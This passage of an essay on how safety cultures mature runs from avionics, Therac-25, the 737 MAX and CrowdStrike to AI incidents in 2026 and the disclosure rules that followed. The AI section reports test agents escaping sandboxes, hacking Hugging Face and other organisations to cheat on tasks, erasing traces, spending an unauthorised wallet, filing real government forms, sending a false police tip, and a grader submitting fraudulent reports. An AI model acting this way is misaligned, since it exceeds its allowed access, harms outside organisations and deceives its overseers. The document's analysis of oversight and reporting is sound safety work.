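| C | Significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Cause minor difficulties | No figure | 28 |
| E | Nothing that affects safety | No figure | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from simple arithmetic. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 kinds of catastrophic failure. To expect no more than one catastrophe in the life of the fleet, engineers must keep each kind of failure below about one per billion flight hours.

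Nobody can test for such a low failure rate directly. A table in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) implies that engineers would have to run a program for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to be 95 percent confident of it. They would normally have to start again whenever they changed the code.

DO-178B relies instead on evidence that the code does what its written requirements say and nothing else. Developers trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and people outside the team do some of the checking. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program should allow reverse thrust only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the pilot has pulled a lever, testers must try both conditions together and each one alone. Code that these tests never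 reach may do something the requirements don't call for.

Rushby, a computer scientist, pointed out a gap in the reasoning. The acceptable failure rates are probabilities, whereas the objectives concern correctness, and hardly anyone had explained why meeting more of them should make failures rarer. He suggested connecting the two through the chance that the software is imperfect:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

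Judging by incidents in flight, he thought recent aircraft software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Once in 10 million hours is a hundred times the target failure rate for Level A. If testing of the complete aircraft keeps the last term below one in 1,000, the Level A objectives may only be limiting imperfect programs to about one in 10,000. The good record of aircraft software may therefore owe a lot to testing that DO-178B does not cover.

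### Whether the standard came before the deaths

The 1992 version, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, explains in its introduction that RTCA wrote the original because the spread of software through aircraft had created a need for guidance. The stated reason was a new hazard rather than a crash. Nearly thirty years after the first version, Rushby wrote that nobody had yet attributed a crash in passenger service to software error.

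*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) made a similar claim about a world fleet of more than 22,000 jets. By 2022, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Daniels and Tudor had narrowed the claim to say that no passenger aircraft had been lost because software developed under DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly.

The narrower wording matters because software that met its requirements had already contributed to deaths. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on one side first, and its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main wheels carried weight. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. At São Paulo in 2007, the pilot of another A320 pulled back only one thrust lever because the other engine's reverser was out of order. The software would not deploy either reverser unless both levers were back, which contributed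 to an accident that killed 199 people.

DO-178 came more than ten years before Warsaw. Considered as its own field, airborne software is a good example of people taking strict precautions against a hazard before it had killed airline passengers, though these precautions came after many deaths in aviation as a whole. Regulators can derive the one-in-a-billion figure from the record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours, a tenth of them caused by system failures. Rushby attributed the software's record partly to the industry's thorough accident investigations and long experience.

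No one knows which parts of the standard protect passengers. Daniels complained that no public data existed on this, and cited an analysis of aircraft software that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. He feared that a company trying to save money might drop a step that mattered.

### How the Space Shuttle group studied its errors

Four computers on the Space Shuttle ran identical software and voted on every decision, so that one broken machine could not take control. Because identical programs contain the same errors, NASA added a fifth computer with different software (Fishman, 1996, *They Write the Right Stuff*). The astronaut Mike Mullane wrote in a letter published by Amazing Stories (2015) that crews never switched to it in 135 missions.

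The group that wrote the main software encouraged rivalry between its programmers and the verifiers who checked their work. A database recorded every change to the code and every error. When someone found an error, the group corrected it, then identified and changed the step that had let it in instead of blaming the programmer. For example, if a programmer had entered feet where the program expected meters, the group could correct the number, add units to the inspectors' checklist, and search the rest of the code for similar errors.

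The group separately tracked errors that could have killed a crew. Orr (2015) described how the group recorded when each error entered the software and when someone found it. A long gap meant that several rounds of checking had missed the error. These records also gave the group data for estimating reliability, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996).

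Fishman reported that the group was already world-class in the mid-1980s and cut its error rate by 90 percent over the next ten years. This is strong evidence that people working on lethal software can learn from errors found on the ground. Deaths still had some influence on the group, though. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains that NASA added independent checking of the software partly because of recommendations after the *Challenger* accident, which software had not caused. Around the time of the accident, managers suggested cutting back the group's expensive tests because they considered them unnecessary so late in the program.

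### The Therac-25 and the false confidence of safe years

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government files. Three patients died of their injuries or resulting complications, although one of them already had terminal cancer.

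The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had built an earlier model, the Therac-20, with independent circuits that stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. For the Therac-25, it relied largely on software. One person wrote the program, reusing some code from earlier machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number.

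The mode was critical because the machine could treat patients in two ways. It could spread a weak electron beam over the patient or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it struck the patient.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished within eight seconds, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets, so it missed the change and left part of the machine set for X-rays and part for electrons. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, because the overdose had overwhelmed its sensors.

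Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 his doctor had prescribed. He died five months after the accident.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the clinic that an overdose was impossible. The clinic began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second man received a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. He had to practice until he typed fast enough before he could produce the fault at will.

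The clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before the first accident. If each had about 20 sessions, that makes 10,000 safe treatments, which is enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence only that overdoses happened less than once in about 3,300 treatments. Even that conclusion is too strong, because the risk grew as the operator gained experience and typed faster. Daniels and Tudor give a simpler example of why past success can mislead. A program that mishandles leap days can run perfectly from 1 March 2016 until 28 February 2020 and fail the next day.

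There had also been near misses that nobody recognized. The Therac-20 contained the same programming error, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began making mistakes at the console. Staff treated this as a nuisance until a physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents and traced the cause.

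AECL had also falsely reassured its customers. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce that failure either. It then said its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because of this figure. In January 1987, a different error caused another overdose at the same hospital. Every 256th time the program ran a certain routine, a counter returned to zero and the program skipped a check on the machine's position.

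Medical accelerators had caused few serious accidents since the 1960s, and one medical physicist suggested that the profession had been "spoiled by this success". But some people were worried before the Therac-25 overdoses, and Leveson and Turner note that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up a task group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979. The overdoses intensified the group's work, and pressure from users and regulators eventually made AECL add hardware protection to the machine.

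The Therac-25 deaths led to repairs on that machine, but they were not enough to bring a mature safety culture to the whole field. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that similar overdoses were still happening 30 years later and that American regulation of medical software remained weak.

### The 737 MAX and software that worked as specified

Leveson also wrote that the way engineers identify safety requirements had changed little in 30 years. She argued that almost all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the deadliest example.

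The aircraft's larger engines sat farther forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to bring the nose down by moving the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, report that Boeing classified an MCAS failure as only a "major" hazard. MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a fault. But in a simulator in 2012, one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

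The classification put the software at Level C and let it depend on a single sensor. Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, but did not test the hazards of this change in a simulator or test repeated activation of MCAS. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

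Meeting the nine extra objectives for Level A would probably not have prevented the crashes, because the code met its requirements. Classifying the hazard correctly might have prevented them, since aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Under DO-178B, the amount of checking depended on Boeing's judgment of the hazard, and checking the code could not correct that judgment.

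Rushby had identified the weak point seven years before the first crash. He found that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements, and suspected that they arose when engineers translated requirements for the aircraft into requirements for its software. Most of his evidence came from incidents in which nobody died. The aviation industry, like the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island, had useful warnings from near misses and did not do enough about them.

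After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA blamed the Lion Air pilots and reminded others of an existing procedure. MCAS had still not been corrected when the second crash came less than five months later. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabilizer among the safety issues it reviewed. Boeing's changes, which required no scientific discovery, made MCAS compare two sensors, activate only once per event and never move the stabilizer further than pilots could counteract by pulling on the control column.

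### Site reliability engineering and a budget for failure

Engineers who run large online services have developed a culture in which some failure is acceptable. Ben Treynor Sloss founded site reliability engineering at Google in 2003. His central idea, according to Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, was that 100 percent is the wrong reliability target for almost everything. Each further gain costs much more than the last, and users barely notice it because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. Google's *Embracing Risk* recommends making a service only as reliable as it needs to be.

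A team first sets a service level objective, which is a target for how much of the time a service must work. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. Over 30 days, a 99.9 percent target allows 43.2 minutes of outage, and a 99.99 percent target allows 4.3. A team can also count failed requests. Alvidrez (2015) suggested that a web service promising its customers 99.9 percent might aim internally for 99.95 percent. With 10 million requests a month, its engineers would try to keep failures below 5,000, although the promise allowed 10,000.

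The team may spend its error budget on anything, though O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* says that ideally all of it would go to launching new features quickly. If failures use up the budget, the team typically stops launching and works on reliability. This settles in advance when reliability takes priority over new features, which is part of what a safety culture has to decide. Developers who want to launch and operators who want stability therefore don't have to argue over every release.

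Staged releases and rollbacks help a team stay within the budget. In a staged release, which AI developers have also adopted, engineers send a change to a small share of users before everyone gets it. A half-hour outage uses about 70 percent of a 43.2-minute budget if it affects all users, but less than 1 percent if it affects only 1 percent of them. Engineers also keep the previous version ready so that they can roll back a bad change before they understand what is wrong with it.

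Some companies deliberately cause failures in their own systems. In the early 2010s Netflix developed Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours. If the service can't handle the loss of a server, engineers find out while they are at work.

After a serious outage, the team holds a blameless review, which looks for causes in the system without punishing honest mistakes. In February 2017 an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended, disrupting many websites for about four hours. Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and block any command that would leave too few running.

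Engineers developed these habits without anyone dying from an outage. Online services fail often, customers notice at once and the company loses money, so engineers get the prompt feedback that backcountry skiers lack. The evidence that the habits work comes mostly from the companies that practice them, but their origin supports the view that a field can learn safety from recoverable failures rather than deaths.

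A search engine has little power to kill, so Google's reliability culture doesn't refute the claim that a lethal field needs deaths before its safety culture can mature. Software engineers also borrowed some of their practices, and Google's handbook traces blameless review to aviation and health care, where mistakes can be fatal.

### When failures cannot be undone

Site reliability engineering works only if engineers can detect a failure, contain it and reverse it. A 99.9 percent target would have allowed the Tyler clinic ten failures in 10,000 treatments. The Therac-25 would have met that target even though it gave two patients there fatal overdoses.

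On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to computers running Windows. Its software looks for intruders from deep inside the operating system, so when it crashed, the whole computer did too. The new file made the software try to read a 21st item from a list of 20. This mismatch had existed for months, but earlier files had not used the last item. CrowdStrike later said it had trusted the new file partly because those earlier files had worked, which was much the same mistake as trusting the Therac-25 because it had run safely for years.

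CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but sent data files like this one to all its customers at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million computers had crashed. If it had first sent the file to 1 percent of those computers and noticed the problem, about 85,000 would have crashed.

After CrowdStrike withdrew the file, many of the computers still crashed at startup before they could download a correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centers lost service. CrowdStrike detected the failure fairly quickly but did not contain it and could not reverse it remotely.

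The company then began releasing data files in stages and let customers decide when to accept them. Microsoft developed a way to remotely repair Windows computers that cannot start. The companies made these substantial reforms although no death had been confirmed.

But Google, where site reliability engineering began, had not fully applied that lesson by 12 June 2025, when its cloud service had a similar failure. Like CrowdStrike, Google had released its code in stages but not its data. The new code went out region by region, but the faulty part did not run until someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the code crashed everywhere. Engineers identified the cause in about ten minutes and began switching off the faulty code within the hour, though one large region took almost three hours to recover. Because Google could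 reverse the failure, the outage did much less damage than CrowdStrike's.

Leveson warned in 2017 that developers of safety-critical software were adopting practices suited to websites. Hospitals and emergency services can also come to depend on systems whose engineers are used to undoing their mistakes. In September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus upgraded a firewall and unknowingly blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours. Ordinary calls still worked, so the company's alarms did not reveal the problem, and call center staff did not pass on customers' warnings to people who could act on them. The authorities linked the outage to at least two deaths. By the time engineers knew about the fault and could reverse the upgrade, the harm could not be undone.

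## AI failures from 2018 to 2026, and the reporting systems built in response

AI systems have already contributed to people's deaths. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida in 2016, and a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Several families have since sued chatbot companies over the suicides of relatives. But AI developers built most of their reporting systems in 2026 in response to failures that killed nobody. In those cases, AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, submitted false information to other organizations or broke into their computers.

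### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, but she was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 350 feet away. At the car's speed, about 43 miles an hour, braking to a stop takes about 90 feet. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Because false alarms were common,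 they had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, and they had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving.

The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its test drivers and doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no manager responsible for assessing risk, and it had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

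Uber also had warnings. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, its test cars were in 37 crashes and lesser incidents while driving themselves, although in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Information, a technology news site, later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, had emailed executives five days before her death to say that the cars were hitting things too often.

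Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put a second employee back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It sold the self-driving unit in 2020. Since June 2021, the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The rule covers only vehicles, not chatbots or agents.

### Lawsuits over suicides

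Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

It is established that the boys died and that they had used the chatbots heavily, but not that the chatbots helped cause their deaths. Garcia alleged that Character.AI had designed its characters in a way that made her son emotionally dependent on them. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged their son from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that the Raines' son had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek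 help more than 100 times. In May 2025 a judge let most of Garcia's case go forward, but at that stage a court assumes that the allegations are true. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether her allegations were true.

Counting users who died by suicide can't establish whether chatbots contributed to the deaths either. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so at that rate roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Transcripts of conversations are better evidence, though they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

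The companies changed their products. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations that November, 21 months after Setzer's death and 13 months after his mother sued. As in anesthesiology, lawsuits and publicity seem to explain the timing better than the deaths alone. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

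### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were largely looking for ways to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

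OpenAI had early warnings. In late May a team there saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. At about the same time the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. But the team's observation did not reach the people who needed it. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal system. Security staff repaired the system without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed.

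The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI led staff there to investigate, and the next day they realised that the alert and the intrusion were connected. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, one day after its staff made the connection but about seven weeks after the first warning.

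OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning models write down as they work. It ran them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had by then improved the monitors using what it knew about the incident. The US Navy had a similar gap in coverage before it lost the *Thresher*, when its strictest rules applied to the reactor but not the seawater pipes.

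OpenAI responded by pausing some of its latest models' training, moving staff to safety work and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures slow the company's work and cost it money.

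OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the case mainly as a security problem and later as one of misalignment, meaning that the models acted in ways their developers had not intended. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on 26 August. Carson (2026), who heads an advocacy group that wants reporting to be compulsory, objected in *The people building the most powerful AI* that OpenAI had controlled the investigation's timing and scope.

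### A wiki, a Medicare portal and a growing list

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant wiki for German software developers. They found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

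OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government about an intrusion there. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Documents released by the government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show where the time went:

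- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past runs.
- The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 29 days later, at an address for tips from the public.
- Agency staff noticed the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent it.
- The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

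More than half of the delay may have come before OpenAI knew there was anything to report, but Albanese complained that the company had still taken too long. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might have been affected.

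On 16 September OpenAI began publishing a list of cases in which its models had misbehaved. The list grew from six cases to 19 by 16 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had learned of them or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

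Some of the cases also involved the automated graders meant to judge the models' behavior. One grader did not consistently mark the hospital data download as a problem. On 6 October, another tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

### What Anthropic found in its records

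After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar cases and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). If each break-in occurred in a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that checked 1,000 runs would have a 98 percent chance of finding none.

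Even the larger search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an initial scan to select 9.2 million for one of its models to review. The review found no other cases as serious. Using one AI model to look for misbehavior by others makes a search this large practical, but the results depend on the reviewing model's judgment.

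All four incidents happened in tests built by one contractor, a startup called Irregular, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Irregular was also running the tests in which a Meta model and Google's Gemini hacked other companies. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Google's happened in May, but Ortutay reports that Google disclosed it on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. The public learned of the incidents at the three companies over seven weeks.

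On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case, in which an Anthropic model had gone beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs and had affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

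On 9 October Anthropic disclosed some less serious cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them. Anthropic found the problem itself and told the government.

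Another model, which was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable.

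Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that these cases had done minimal harm. It still changed its training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

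### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Smaller organizations have had similar failures. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research group. They tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one.

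Both organizations published reports on the same day in November, within about six weeks of the incident. Neely (2026) points out in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that nobody had required them to publish. Trajectory admitted that its supervision had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterward. Neely thinks each side was candid mainly because it was certain the other would publish, which is a weaker incentive when the victim doesn't know anything has happened.

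### Deadlines for disclosure

AI companies had some arrangements for sharing information before the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2025) described an agreement among leading developers to tell one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous new capabilities, but found few details of how they used it. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, published a brief on the subject, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. In September, Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the industry still had no explicit standards for public disclosure.

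OpenAI therefore wrote its own. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company committed to tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026) describes the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. The company publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organizations, take longer. Employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

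These deadlines apply only after someone has noticed a case and reviewers have assigned it to a track. They would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, which would probably have gone on the slowest track because it involved another organization.

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force then assigned a senior defense official, Emil Michael, to design a process for companies to do so. A rule about prompt disclosure does not address slow detection, which caused most of the delay in the Philadelphia case. The model sent the tip in July, but Anthropic did not detect it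 until late September and told the police in early October.

In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has put in place. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company, but actions directed mainly by an outside attacker are excluded. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had also separated harm caused by AI systems from attacks on those systems.

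The guidance also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. It recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, investigate root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. A company that followed it would have investigated what OpenAI's team saw in May before running more tests.

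### What the laws require

Laws on AI incidents use higher thresholds than the federal guidance.

| Jurisdiction | Developers covered | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
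| New York, from January 2027 | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models of similar size | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |
| European Union, since August 2025 | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | "Serious incidents", such as deaths and major damage | Under a voluntary code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |

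Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law similar to California's also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits will begin in 2028 and could reveal problems that a company has missed or chosen not to report.

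California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, apparently because it did too little harm. The state's act covers deaths and injuries caused by losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or altering one. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

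The act's remaining category fits more closely. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and Carson writes that they tried to erase traces of their actions. The test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The officials could reasonably have decided that this did not show a greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

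With a lower threshold, the public would have learned little more about the Hugging Face intrusion, because the victim had already announced it. A lower threshold would have mattered more for the wiki, which had hardly any users left to complain. European law might not have helped in that case. The Next Web notes that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category.

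### Criticism of the reporting systems

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the research organization GovAI, argues that existing laws do not reliably bring incidents to light or help the industry learn from them. The public had learned of that year's incidents from developers, a company breached in one of them, independent researchers and government testers, but not through mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with their competitors.

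GovAI wants the law to cover near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents happened. It recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on what data companies must keep. It also wants developers to make plans to fix failures, and someone to check that the plans are carried out. The October guidance adopted some of the same ideas a month later, but it is voluntary.

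GovAI also proposes experimenting with legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Companies may need it because, as Hoefer explains, a useful report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor could use all of those facts against the company. The protection would need limits like those on the protection for American pilots who report to NASA, or it could shield reckless companies.

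More reports will not help much if nobody can compare them, and Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that there are no standards for describing or analyzing AI incidents. They also criticize New York for regulating models according to the computing power used to train them, because they think the risk depends more on an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it. Developers can't observe the incidents caused by models they have released for anyone to download, so Matias and Zhang want the companies that deploy such models to report too.

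### METR's review of Anthropic

Most incident reports describe a failure that has already happened. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from its current models. In one, it claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed the claim on 20 October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

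METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. In Trevor Kletz's terms, this is like a chemical plant that is safe because it stores little flammable liquid, regardless of the condition of its valves. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

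METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to let outsiders see more than a company publishes, and Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see and criticize the material. But other readers have to trust METR's judgment of examples they cannot examine.

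### Where the practices stand on the maturity ladder

AI developers have some practices that are much more mature than others, so they do not fit on a single rung of Hudson's ladder (pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive, generative).

| Practice | Closest rung | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
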